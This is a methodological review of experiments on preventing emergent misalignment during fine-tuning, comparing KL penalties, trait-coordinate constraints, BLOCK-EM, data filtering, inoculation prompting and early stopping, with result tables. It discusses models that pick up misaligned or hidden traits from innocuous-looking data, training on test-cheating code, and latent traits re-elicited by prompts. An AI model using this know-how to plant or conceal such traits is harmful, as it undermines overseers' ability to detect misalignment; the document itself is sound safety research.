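Equal task fit is usually the most useful basis for deciding between two methods. Equal side behaviour suits a developer who has to meet a fixed limit. Both comparisons can be made from the same pair of trade-off curves, read in different directions, so publishing the curves supports both. Equal output drift and equal weight distance are better for questions about mechanism, because they directly test whether the targeted method did more than keep the model close to its starting point.

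The experimenter should measure drift after training, with every added vector and projection switched off. In steered training, for example, KL measured with the vector on reflects both the change in the weights and the vector's direct effect.

### One coordinate against the whole output

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, compare a targeted constraint with a full KL sweep. They test both on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to the trait. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a system prompt to be evil, writes continuations of number sequences. A second copy without that prompt trains on up to 10,000 of them for ten epochs, and afterwards gives misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

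Their constraint acts on a single number computed from the model's outputs, so it isn't a target direction in activation space. They wrote five questions about topics such as money and power, with two safe and two harmful answers each. They then recorded how likely the starting model finds these answers under malicious and safe system prompts, and fitted a weighted sum w that separates the two kinds of prompt. If ℓ holds the average log probabilities of the fixed answers, training changes this coordinate by

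δ = w · (ℓ − ℓ₀).

The penalty is zero while δ stays between −τ and τ. Outside that range, it grows with the square of the distance from δ to the nearer limit. The value of τ is set from the variation between questions in the starting model.

The results for malicious answers, with standard deviations over three training seeds, are:

| Method | Misaligned answers (%) | Accuracy on the number task |
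|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.55 ± 2.44 | 0.9987 |
| Constraint on one coordinate | 6.45 ± 5.25 | 0.9988 |
| KL, λ = 0.5 | 26.29 ± 1.08 | 0.9916 |
| KL, λ = 1 | 20.06 ± 3.75 | 0.9636 |
| KL, λ = 1.5 | 13.58 ± 3.89 | 0.9338 |
| KL, λ = 2 | 9.87 ± 5.24 | 0.9111 |
| KL, λ = 5 | 3.57 ± 3.19 | 0.8755 |

No tested KL setting has exactly the constraint's misalignment rate of 6.45%, but linear interpolation gives an estimate. That rate lies 54% of the way from 9.87% to 3.57%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.9111 − 0.54 × 0.0356, or about 0.892. At the same misalignment rate, KL therefore lowers accuracy by about 11 points, while the constraint does not lower it. Liu and colleagues give the reduction as roughly 12 points because they use the nearest tested setting that reaches an equal or lower rate. To match the constraint's accuracy, KL would have to be weaker than 0.5, which would leave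 between 26% and 30% of answers misaligned.

The spread between seeds is nearly as large as the constraint's mean misalignment rate. With three seeds, the standard error is about 3 points for both the constraint and KL at λ = 2, so their misalignment rates are indistinguishable. The difference in accuracy is more robust. Even if the constraint's true misalignment rate were two standard errors higher, at 12.5%, matching it with KL would still lower accuracy by about 7 points.

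The sweep also shows that a penalty's coefficient is a poor guide to its effect across experiments. Here a KL coefficient of 0.5 removed about a tenth of the misalignment, whereas Kaczér and colleagues removed over 90% with 0.1. The data differ, and the code may also differ in whether it sums or averages over tokens.

Liu and colleagues appear to measure accuracy on the training sequences. The continuations are more or less arbitrary numbers, so a model can only reach 99.9% by memorising them, and losing 11 points of accuracy may not matter. A KL penalty on those sequences would also directly oppose the memorisation, but Liu and colleagues don't say which text they compute it on. Loss on held-out sequences would show whether the KL penalty stops the model from learning anything useful.

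The two methods also use different information. The constraint uses five questions with labelled safe and harmful answers, and some of these closely resemble the eight evaluation questions. One asks for the fastest way to earn money with little effort, and the evaluation asks how to make a quick buck. A fairer comparison would compute the KL penalty on the same five questions. If the penalty then worked as well at the same accuracy, the benefit would come from restraining the model on relevant questions, and the trait coordinate would add nothing.

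### Did a random coordinate work too?

Liu and colleagues did constrain a random coordinate, but only in a different task, where a student model picks up a teacher's preference for owls from numbers the teacher generated. The student named owls in 15.4% of answers without a penalty, 2.0% when the owl coordinate was constrained, and 13.0% when a random coordinate orthogonal to it was constrained. Constraining an arbitrary coordinate was therefore not enough to produce most of the reduction. They don't report how far the random coordinate would have moved without the constraint, so there may have been less movement to prevent than on the owl coordinate.

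Liu and colleagues also built a coordinate from the same prompts after shuffling the animal labels. Constraining it lowered the owl rate to 2.6%, almost as far as the real constraint did. Yet the owl coordinate still drifted by 1.9, compared with 8.3 without a penalty and practically zero under the real constraint, so a good part of the supposed cause remained. They accept that specificity is clearest for the internal coordinate. The behavioural result suggests that restraining the model's answers about favourite animals is enough to lower the owl rate, more or less regardless of which animal the coordinate represents.

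Neither control exists for malicious answers, so the 6.45% result could have the same explanation. Constraining animal preferences can also lower accuracy, as it did by 3.5 to 4.3 points in Llama-3.1-8B, and the KL sweep covers only Qwen.

### Staying close in the weights

Drake and Eberstadt applied an L2-SP penalty while fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. They wanted to explain why full fine-tuning on these data produced almost no misalignment, although training low-rank adapters did produce it. If the larger size of the full update were the reason, limiting its size should have made misalignment appear. They conclude that the update's structure matters, rather than its size.

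The experiment can test that idea because misalignment had plenty of room to rise. It can't show that L2-SP prevents misalignment, since misalignment was already close to zero without the penalty. A stronger penalty can only lower the coding skill, and one strong enough to stop the weights moving would leave the model with neither the skill nor the misalignment. That would look like prevention to someone who hadn't seen the unpenalised run. Their rank-32 adapter on insecure code or full fine-tuning on bad medical advice would leave room for the penalty to reduce misalignment.

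L2-SP may be an easy baseline for a targeted method to beat. Soligo and colleagues (2026), cited by Kaczér and colleagues, argue in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller change in the weights than learning only the narrow behaviour. If so, a penalty on weight distance would favour the broad solution over a narrow one that fits the task equally well.

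Drake and Eberstadt's rank results are also evidence against equating closeness to the original model with safety. They cite earlier work by Biderman and colleagues, in which low-rank adapters learned less of a new domain than full fine-tuning but preserved more of the model's old performance. Yet in their own runs on insecure code, the lowest rank produced the most misalignment. At least on these data, a model can apparently keep more of its old skills and still lose more of its alignment. Experimenters should therefore report forgetting, weight distance and output drift separately rather than treat them as one quantity.

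### When the task contradicts the starting model

A KL penalty impairs learning when the task requires answers to which the starting model assigns very low probability. Kaczér and colleagues built an arithmetic task to show this effect. Tier 0, the easiest, uses the operators +, −, × and ÷ in their ordinary meanings, and the higher tiers swap those meanings. The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent, from single runs, alongside results for their Faroese reading task.

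| | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.82 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 37.00 | 30.00 | 34.30 | 37.68 | 41.60 |
| KL penalty | 48.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 44.55 |
| LDIFS | 36.00 | 29.40 | 34.90 | 37.69 | 39.45 |

With the KL penalty, accuracy on every swapped tier is exactly what it was before training. The penalised model does best on ordinary arithmetic and beats the unpenalised one on Faroese. Kaczér and colleagues found the same improvement on Faroese when they repeated the runs with more seeds.

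Both the swapped tiers and the Faroese task start at or near zero, so the starting score doesn't predict where the KL penalty will prevent learning. The probability that the starting model assigns to the required tokens likely matters more. In the swapped arithmetic, it assigns high probability to a different answer. The Faroese answers are phrases from a passage in the prompt, so the model may already give them a fair probability and only need to learn which phrase to pick and how to present it. The experimenter can check this before training by computing the starting model's per-token loss on the target answers.

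The size of the coefficient doesn't explain the complete failure. Take a single token where the starting model is certain of the ordinary answer, and let q be the trained model's probability for the swapped one. With the starting model first in the divergence, the total loss is

−log q − λ log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 0.1, the trained model should therefore give the swapped answer a probability of 0.91. With the arguments the other way round, and a starting probability of one in a million, the best value is still about 0.69. Neither figure fits an accuracy of zero. The penalty may have entered the loss on a larger scale than its coefficient suggests, for instance because the code summed it over tokens and averaged the task loss. Reporting the measured divergence alongside λ would help settle the question.

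In reinforcement learning, performance falls more gradually as the penalty increases. On the school maths problems, a KL penalty of 0.1 lowered accuracy by only three points, but penalties of 0.3 and 1 lowered it from 90.7% to 78.3% and 61.3% respectively. The strongest penalty left the model slightly worse than before training.

Bad medical or legal advice also contradicts what an aligned starting model would say, though less sharply than swapped operators do. Part of a targeted method's advantage over KL on such data may therefore arise because the KL penalty opposes learning the task. Comparing the methods at equal task fit accounts for this disadvantage but doesn't remove it. A second run with the KL penalty applied on harmless prompts would separate the effect of opposing the task from the benefit of knowing which trait to target.

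### BLOCK-EM against KL

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that *BLOCK-EM* removed more misalignment than a KL penalty at comparable task behaviour. In most of the six training domains, the task was to give bad advice, so the KL penalty had the same disadvantage as in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, at least if it was applied to the training data.

Their plot averages relative reductions, (untreated rate − treated rate) / untreated rate, over the six domains. So a drop in misalignment from 4% to 2% in one domain counts as much as a drop from 40% to 20% in another, although the first could easily be noise.

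*BLOCK-EM* also acts on a different part of the network from KL, the twentieth of 32 layers rather than the output. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu moved their penalty to the final layer, it became substantially weaker. Some of its advantage over KL could therefore come from intervening in the middle of the network, whatever the features represent.

The missing control is a general penalty at the same depth. An LDIFS term on the twentieth layer alone would penalise movement of the activations there in every direction. The experimenter would raise its coefficient until task fit matched that of the *BLOCK-EM* run, then compare misalignment and coherence. If the general penalty did as well, the 20 features would be unnecessary. If it left more misalignment, depth could not explain *BLOCK-EM*'s advantage, and the result would be much stronger evidence for those features than a comparison with KL can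 provide.

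## Filtering, adding or reframing the training data

A penalty requires control over the training loss, and steering or ablation also requires access to the activations. Someone who can edit only the training file can remove examples, add new ones or put an instruction in front of each. If these edits work as well as steering or ablation, at equal task fit and capability loss, the developer gains nothing from access to the activations. Data edits need their own controls because removing or adding examples changes the length of training, and adding an instruction makes the training prompts differ from the evaluation prompts.

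### Filtering and random removal

To filter a dataset, the experimenter scores every example for the unwanted trait, removes a fixed share with the highest scores, and retrains from the starting model. The simplest score is a judge model's rating of each training answer. This rating uses only the text, so it is the best test of whether the activations are needed.

A projection score uses the target direction v instead. The experimenter runs the starting model on each training answer and averages the activations over the answer's tokens. Subtracting the same average for the model's own answer to that prompt removes most of the effect of the topic:

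score = (mean activation on the training answer − mean activation on the model's own answer) · v.

Drake and Eberstadt note that Chen and colleagues' *Persona Vectors* also screens training data by a projection difference. Comparing such a filter with steering along the same direction v shows whether v is more useful for choosing the data or for changing the training.

An influence score estimates how much training on each example makes the model misbehave. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on example i, and g_m the gradient of the loss on a fixed set of misaligned answers. A small gradient step of size η on example i lowers the loss on the misaligned answers by about η gᵢ · g_m, so the examples with the largest products are the ones to remove. The estimate holds only near the weights where the experimenter computed the gradients, so averaging it over several checkpoints of an untreated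 run helps.

The filtered run should take as many gradient steps as the untreated one. With 5,400 examples in batches of 16, one pass takes 338 steps. Removing 20% of the examples leaves 4,320, so one pass takes only 270 steps. Training for a fifth fewer steps could lower misalignment by itself. Reaching 338 steps takes about 1.25 passes over the filtered data, and the learning-rate schedule has to cover all 338.

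The filtered run now differs from the untreated one because it has fewer distinct examples and repeats some of them. To control for both differences, the experimenter removes 20% of the examples at random, trains for the same 338 steps, and repeats this with several random draws. If misalignment is 20% without treatment, 17% after random removal and 8% after filtering, the choice of examples accounts for 9 of the 12 percentage points. A filter may also remove examples of some lengths or topics more often than others, in which case the random draw should remove the same mix.

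### When filtering is not a fair rival

Filtering works best when a minority of the examples are faulty. Two toy datasets of school maths problems in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrate this. In one, half the answers are in Spanish and half in French, so removing the Spanish half could stop the model from learning to answer in Spanish. In the other, every answer is in Spanish and in capital letters, so removing the Spanish answers would leave no examples to teach the model to write in capitals.

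The usual emergent-misalignment datasets resemble the second case. All 6,000 insecure-code examples contain a security hole, and writing code with such holes is also the task the model is supposed to learn. Removing a fifth of the examples leaves 4,800 with the same fault.

Mixed datasets have a different problem, because a filter may have to catch most of the bad examples before it helps. Drake and Eberstadt report that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect data, and that misalignment appeared at about 75% incorrect data for code but only 25% for health advice. Suppose half the answers in a health dataset are bad. A filter that catches 60% of them and removes no good ones leaves 20 bad answers for every 50 good ones, so 29% of the remaining answers are still bad. To get below 25%, the filter would have to catch more than two thirds of the bad answers.

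Some training data changes a model's behaviour even though no reader could find the fault in it. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of numbers. A model fine-tuned on the lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Tan and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A judge would keep all of the taste examples if it looked for harm and remove them all if it looked for odd tastes. Filtering by projection or influence scores might work better, but showing this would require a comparison with random removal.

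A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that compares filtering with ablation or steering during fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues did not test a filtered condition, and Kaczér and colleagues add and reframe data but do not remove any. Drake and Eberstadt's summary of *Persona Vectors* mentions both projection screening and preventative steering, but no comparison between them. The most informative dataset for such a comparison would be ordinary conversations with some sycophantic answers mixed in, because filtering would have a fair chance of working on it.

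### Benign twins

A benign twin is a dataset with the same prompts but harmless answers, such as secure code in place of insecure code. Training on it shows what fine-tuning on that domain and format does without the harmful answers. This approximates perfect filtering with no loss of examples, but the model no longer learns the narrow harmful task, so this control can't measure how well the model fits that task.

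Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on twins of all four of their datasets. The table gives percentages of answers to general questions. Before training, 0.08% of the model's answers were misaligned and 1.08% were incoherent.

| Data | Misaligned, twin | Misaligned, harmful data | Incoherent, twin | Incoherent, harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.34 | 4.01 | 10.68 | 18.99 |
| Legal | 0.33 | 25.29 | 5.54 | 22.67 |
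| Medical | 0.00 | 19.75 | 0.67 | 11.21 |
| Security | 0.12 | 26.25 | 9.58 | 19.38 |

Practically all the misalignment from training on the three kinds of advice comes from the harmful content. With code, a third of the misalignment and more than half of the rise in incoherence appear even when the training data has no deliberate security holes. A treatment that improves coherence after insecure-code training may therefore be countering a general effect of training on code.

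Using the twin as the baseline also changes the measured task fit on code. The judge counted 14.64% of the answers to held-out coding questions as misaligned for the twin, which was trained on secure code, compared with 2.96% for the starting model. The KL penalty retained 47% of the task fit on insecure code when measured from the starting model, but only 30% when measured from the twin, because part of the apparent skill comes from training on code of any kind.

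An experimenter can also apply the treatment to the twin and subtract whatever it does there:

specific effect = (untreated − treated on harmful data) − (untreated − treated on the twin).

If steering lowers incoherence equally on both datasets, the specific effect is zero, and steering is probably acting as a general regulariser.

The two sets of answers can still differ in more than harmfulness. For legal, medical and security advice, the language model Claude wrote both the good and bad answers, and the bad ones were then filtered to keep only subtle answers that two other models judged dangerous. This filtering could change their length or tone, which the experimenter should check. Some datasets come with no benign version. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on two of these, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and got misalignment rates of 13.9%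 and 6.4% respectively. Without benign versions to compare against, nobody can say exactly how much of this misalignment is due to the harm in the answers.

### Adding general examples

A developer can also mix in harmless examples on other subjects instead of removing harmful ones. Kaczér and colleagues drew theirs from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic instruction-following dataset, and spread them evenly through the training data. They tried adding between 1% and 50% of the original number of examples. Adding 5% lengthens the 338-step run by only 17 steps, but adding 50% lengthens it to 506 steps, so a large addition needs an untreated run of the same length for comparison.

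They compared random examples with examples chosen by a loss gap. Let L_aligned be an aligned model's average loss per token on an example's answer, and L_mis the average of the same loss over several deliberately misaligned models. The score is

s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε).

A high score means that misaligned models assign the answer a much lower probability than the aligned model does, so a model that drifts toward misalignment will have a high loss on it. None of the misaligned models had been trained on the dataset under test, as in practice, where a provider would not have seen a customer's harmful data in advance.

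The constant ε stops very easy answers from dominating the ranking. Suppose the aligned loss on one answer is 0.8 and the misaligned loss is 1.2, while on a short answer they are 0.02 and 0.06. Without ε, the scores are 0.5 and 2, so the short answer ranks higher even though its losses differ by only 0.04. With ε = 0.1, the scores are 0.44 and 0.33, so the first answer ranks higher.

Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, since misaligned models often fail to refuse where an aligned model would. Adding them made the fine-tuned models answer general questions incoherently more often. Kaczér and colleagues therefore dropped every answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" in its first ten words. The table gives the share of incoherent answers to general questions, averaged over the four harmful datasets and calculated from their published rates.

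| Added data | Random, 7B | Selected, refusals kept, 7B | Selected, refusals removed, 7B | Random, 32B | Selected, refusals removed, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 1% | 12.1 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| 5% | 18.5 | 17.0 | 13.4 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| 20% | 29.6 | 16.5 | 12.8 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 26.4 | 16.8 | 13.4 | 7.1 | 9.0 |

In the 7B model, larger amounts of random data raised incoherence well above the untreated level, while selected data kept it below that level. In the 32B model, random data did no harm and selection did not help. The evidence that selection helps coherence therefore comes only from the smaller model, with one run per setting.

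It is also unclear whether selecting data by the loss gap itself reduces misalignment. With 5% added data and refusals kept, the selected data left as much misalignment as random data at 7B and about twice as much at 32B (11.3% against 5.2% on average). It did better than random data only after the refusals were removed. The missing control is random data with the refusals removed, which would show whether ranking by the loss gap adds anything to the keyword filter.

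Adding the aligned model's own answers to harmless prompts, which act as a sampled KL penalty, also kept incoherence down. At 7B, however, the main comparison gives the same figures for 5% added answers as the sweep gives for 20%. If the sweep is right, adding 5% leaves 2.54% misalignment on legal advice, not 1.33%. That is slightly more than the 2.21% under the KL penalty on the training data, though adding answers still preserves the task fit that the penalty loses.

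### Inoculation prompting and its placebo

Inoculation prompting keeps the training answers unchanged and adds to the prompts an instruction that requests or excuses the bad behaviour. The instruction is left out at evaluation. In Anthropic's example, a model trains on programs written to cheat their tests, and every prompt includes an instruction to cheat. This is the same idea as preventative steering, with an instruction instead of a vector.

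Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three narrow datasets, with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" placed before the training examples. When they evaluated the resulting models without this prompt, the models still showed the narrow behaviour but were far less misaligned than models trained without the prompt. Both groups scored similarly on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

The natural control is an irrelevant prompt of equal length, which makes training differ from evaluation just as much without mentioning the trait. Tan and colleagues ran a close version of this control on insecure code. One of their effective prompts described a model whose code often contains subtle errors. The placebo, which was worded similarly, described a model that users often ask for code, and it did not prevent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also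 found that prompts requesting the trait beat placebo prompts. In its three models of 6.9 billion parameters, a strong prompt cut misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

But irrelevant prompts sometimes work too. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, retested the method in seven set-ups, with one training seed per result. In several set-ups, fixed irrelevant statements, such as one about the rotation of Venus, suppressed part of what the model would otherwise have learned. On insecure code, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment. They explain that the model learns to behave badly only when the fixed prompt is present, so the behaviour seems to vanish when the prompt is absent at evaluation. Even training with one ordinary system prompt and evaluating with another lowered misalignment.

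An untreated run that uses the same prompt for training and evaluation therefore makes the untreated condition look worse than it should, which exaggerates the benefit of inoculation. Riché and Warncke recommend three unrelated system prompts: one for training the baseline, one for the intervention and one for evaluation. They also replaced the single inoculation prompt with many rephrasings, so that no fixed wording could serve as a cue. On insecure code, inoculation then no longer reduced misalignment. Rephrasing may also weaken real inoculation, so this result doesn't show that the original reduction came entirely from the fixed wording.

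Another problem is a prompt that asks for exactly what the data teach. If "give harmful medical advice" already makes the starting model produce the training answers, the loss starts low and the model learns very little. A prompt can also be too weak to elicit the trait. A separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) found that prompts that elicit the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training leave less of it afterwards. In *Inoculation Adapters*, the inoculation prompts often failed to elicit either bad advice or broad misalignment, and a prompt that fails in this way is a weak baseline for a steering vector. Measuring the starting model's loss and behaviour under each prompt would reveal both problems before training.

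Inoculated models may also still have the trait. Tan and colleagues brought misalignment back with the system prompt "You are evil", and to some degree even with "You write secure code". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that prompts bring the trait back more readily when they produce activations similar to those produced by the training prompt. The two-by-two design for steering therefore applies too, with the instruction present or absent in training and at evaluation. For datasets that contain some clean examples, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds varied neutral, unrelated and opposing prompts to those examples to narrow the range of cues that bring the trait back.

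### Inoculation against steering and ablation

Kaczér and colleagues compared inoculation with preventative steering, but did not match the two on how well the model learned the training data. With a 32B model trained on medical data, steering prevented more misalignment, but the steered model hardly learned the task. The inoculated model showed 5.79% general misalignment and still gave bad medical advice in 44.59% of in-domain answers, about 69% of the untreated model's rate.

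A comparison on sycophancy needs to measure whether the model corrects false claims, as well as whether it agrees with them. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models on users' false claims about greatest common divisors. Inoculation rarely led the models to correct the claim, so a score that only counted agreement would have overstated how well it worked.

Drake and Eberstadt also tried inoculation on the same kind of insecure-code run in which they ablated the persona direction. Their prompt presented the code as a requested, legitimate security exercise. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 0.0% of 800 answers, and the share of responses that were coherent code rose from 65% to 87%. But the share of that coherent code that was insecure fell from 27.8% to 9.7%. The two runs are therefore not matched on task fit, since the model kept only about a third of the narrow behaviour.

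The inoculated model may have learned less, or it may have learned to write insecure code only when the prompt presents it as an exercise. Evaluating it with the exercise prompt restored would distinguish these explanations. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with a similar educational excuse still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without it, so inoculation doesn't always reduce fit to the training data.

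If Drake and Eberstadt's ablation experiment measured insecure code in the same way, its random-direction control had roughly the same task fit as the inoculated run. That control still gave 4.4% misaligned answers, so low task fit alone would not explain the inoculated model's 0.0%. Inoculation would also have produced less misalignment and better task fit than ablating the persona direction, without intervening on the activations. Each figure comes from one training seed, and the comparison lacks a run with an irrelevant prompt, which is needed to measure how much changing the prompt contributed.

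Inoculation also brought the learned shift along the persona direction close to zero, so its success is compatible with misalignment spreading through that direction.

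## Early stopping and longer training

An intervention that slows learning leaves a model much like one from an untreated run stopped early, so early stopping serves as a control for slow learning. It is also an alternative method, since it needs no target direction and saves compute. Training longer tests whether the intervention's protection lasts once the model has had more time to fit the data.

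### Matching a checkpoint to the treated run

The experimenter saves checkpoints of the untreated run, more often in the early steps, where the loss falls fastest. They then measure the held-out task loss of each checkpoint and of the finished treated model with its intervention switched off. The fair comparison is with the checkpoint whose loss equals the treated model's. If that loss falls between two checkpoints, the experimenter interpolates between them.

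Here is an example with invented numbers for an untreated run of 300 steps:

| Step of the untreated run | Held-out task loss | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.60 | 1 |
| 120 | 1.42 | 5 |
| 180 | 1.33 | 11 |
| 240 | 1.28 | 17 |
| 300 | 1.25 | 20 |

Suppose the treated run ends at step 300 with a loss of 1.42 and 3% misaligned answers, while the untreated run ends with 20% misaligned answers. The untreated run had the same loss of 1.42 at step 120, when only 5% of its answers were misaligned. Learning less therefore accounts for 15 of the 17 percentage points between the finished runs, and the treatment itself accounts for at most 2.

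As with matched strengths, the experimenter should find the matching step on a few pilot seeds and use that same step for every fresh seed.

Matching checkpoints by loss is unreliable when the loss curve is flat. If the loss in the example fell by only 0.01 between steps 120 and 300, a measurement error of 0.01 would make checkpoints with anything from 5% to 20% misalignment indistinguishable by loss. Reporting the misalignment over the whole range of checkpoints that could match is then more honest.

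In *BLOCK-EM*, which penalises 20 internal features, the final task loss rises only modestly as the penalty gets stronger. This doesn't rule out slow learning, because a modest difference in loss late in a run can correspond to many steps. Ustaomeroglu and Qu plot the loss throughout their one-epoch runs but give misalignment rates only for the finished models, so a reader can't look up how misaligned the unpenalised model was when it reached the penalised model's final loss.

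### Why a mid-run checkpoint differs from a short run

Most fine-tuning runs lower the learning rate toward zero by the last step, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run was not trained at the lowest learning rates. With a linear decay over 300 steps, the learning rate at step 120 is still 60% of its peak. The learning rates up to that step add up to about 96 times the peak, compared with about 60 times in a complete run of 120 steps.

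The small steps at the end of a training schedule usually lower the loss without moving the weights far. A mid-run checkpoint has therefore probably moved further from the starting model than a finished run with the same loss. If moving further increases misalignment, the treated run, which finished its schedule, will look better than it should when compared with that checkpoint.

The experimenter can use the checkpoints only to find roughly the right length, then train short runs of that length with a complete learning-rate schedule. Resuming from the matching checkpoint and decaying the learning rate to zero over a few more steps takes less compute. This extra training lowers the loss a little, so the experimenter has to start from a slightly earlier checkpoint.

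The error may be small in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with five schedules: a cosine decay, a cosine with restarts, and three in which the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls. No schedule gave clearly better alignment at the same or a lower loss. They tested only one model on one dataset, so a new experiment still needs its own check.

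Some commercial fine-tuning services return only the final model, so users have to imitate early stopping by lowering the learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default rate. The model kept 97.7% of the coding skill, while its alignment gap to a model trained on secure code shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56 on a ten-point scale. A targeted method that removes three quarters of the misalignment at a similar task score therefore does no better than lowering the learning rate. However, the task score may have levelled off well before the loss did, so the slower run could have learned less than the 97.7% suggests.

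### When misalignment appears relative to the task

Early stopping works as a defence only if the model learns the task before it becomes misaligned. For insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein found that the model usually learns the task first. They looked for the latest "safe" checkpoint in each affected run, and repeated the analysis for bad medical advice and for TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

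| Training data and side effect | Affected runs | Runs with a safe checkpoint that kept at least 90% of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, broad misalignment | 7 | 5 |
| Insecure code, false answers | 13 | 11 |
| Medical advice, broad misalignment | 12 | 0 |
| Medical advice, false answers | 7 | 4 of the 6 they analysed |

In the two cases where early stopping failed to prevent broad misalignment on code, the model kept 75% and 87% of its progress on the task. With medical advice, misalignment appeared after an average of 39% of the progress on the task, and no stopping point avoided it without giving up too much of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to overlap between the task and the test, since a model that learns to endanger patients has already learned some of what their questions about harm and safety measure.

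Early stopping works well on insecure code, so a positive result there is little evidence for a targeted method unless it outperforms early stopping. On medical advice, early stopping mostly fails. If a method removes the misalignment there while the model still learns the task, the result is hard to explain as slower learning. Kaczér and colleagues got such a result with their weakest steering setting, which left in-domain medical answers as bad as in the untreated run.

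The evidence on code is limited, however. The seven affected runs come from five models, and only two of the twelve open models became misaligned with both training seeds. Those two models have more than 200 billion parameters each, far more than the models in most experiments on steering or ablation during training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work by Arnold and Lörch in which alignment also changed last, after style and persona.

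Stopping early may also hide a trait that the model has partly learned. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained model, while the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved no worse than its counterpart trained on secure code. Any attempt to bring the trait back in an inoculated or steered model therefore needs to be repeated on the early-stopped control.

### Choosing the stopping point by the side behaviour

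Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if its alignment score doesn't differ significantly (p ≥ 0.05) from that of a model trained on secure code. They search backward from the end of the run and take the first checkpoint that passes. They therefore choose the stopping point using the behaviour under study, and they treat a failure to detect misalignment as evidence that there is none.

Their scores for finished models show that the criterion is unreliable. With one seed, Llama-3.1-70B trained on insecure code scored 0.99 points worse than its secure-code counterpart (p = 0.051), so it counted as aligned. Qwen3-30B-Base scored 1.00 points worse (p < 0.001) and counted as misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base scored 1.34 points worse in one run but still counted as aligned (p = 0.205).

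Searching over several checkpoints adds to the problem because it gives a misaligned model more chances to pass as safe. Suppose four checkpoints are all misaligned and the test detects misalignment 80% of the time. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes as safe is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. In two of the eleven TruthfulQA successes, the safe checkpoint was at step 40 of a 43-step run. A p-value fluctuating around 0.05 is a better explanation for this than the model becoming untruthful in the last three steps.

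For a control run, the solution is to pick the checkpoint by task loss alone. A developer who wants to use early stopping as a defence also has to look at the side behaviour. They can use one set of questions to select the checkpoint and a second set to measure its misalignment rate, and they can set a limit on that rate instead of using a significance test.

### A run in which misalignment never appears

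Drake and Eberstadt trained a model that learned to write insecure code but showed almost no broad misalignment. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code for one epoch (one pass through the data) and sampled 800 answers at each of eight checkpoints. The rate of insecure code rose from 3.1% at step 11 to 13.9% at step 67 and ended near 11%. The average security score of the code fell from 77 to the low 30s. Broad misalignment never exceeded 0.75% (6 of 800 answers).

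Full fine-tuning might first bring out the misaligned persona and later suppress it, or it might never bring it out. The checkpoints showed no rise and fall, which suggests that the persona never came out. A switch from prose to code did not hide misalignment, because only 159 of the 800 answers at step 11 were code. The checkpoints could have missed a rise before step 11, and the series has only one seed. But the final weight update also suggests that the persona never came out. When only the largest components of the update were kept, its effect on the activations still pointed away from the persona, however few components were kept.

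Longer training didn't change the result either. Across three learning rates and one to three epochs, at most 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned. In this set-up, stopping early would only reduce the model's skill at the task. The runs also show that a model can learn the task without becoming misaligned.

### BLOCK-EM over further epochs

*BLOCK-EM* suppressed most misalignment in one epoch, but when Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training on bad financial advice, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. In one model they examined closely, trained for two epochs at λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers to held-out questions were misaligned, compared with 40% for an unpenalised model after one epoch.

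The longer runs used a constant learning rate of 3.75 × 10⁻⁵, while the rate in the one-epoch runs decayed linearly from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero. The average rate over the first epoch is the same, but the longer runs have no small final steps, so their results after one epoch are not interchangeable with those of the one-epoch runs. Ustaomeroglu and Qu don't compare the two directly.

The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the 20 features had not become active again. That leaves three possible explanations: the features changed meaning during training, the layers after the penalised one learned to produce misalignment by themselves, or the model learned to use other features at or before the penalised layer.

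Their check on the first explanation is the weakest. After two epochs, the autoencoder that defines the features still reconstructed the activations well. So the features together still describe the activations, but one of them could have taken on a different role without affecting the reconstruction.

To test the second explanation, they froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only the layers up to layer 20, the penalised layer. Misalignment still returned, so its return doesn't depend on changes in the later layers.

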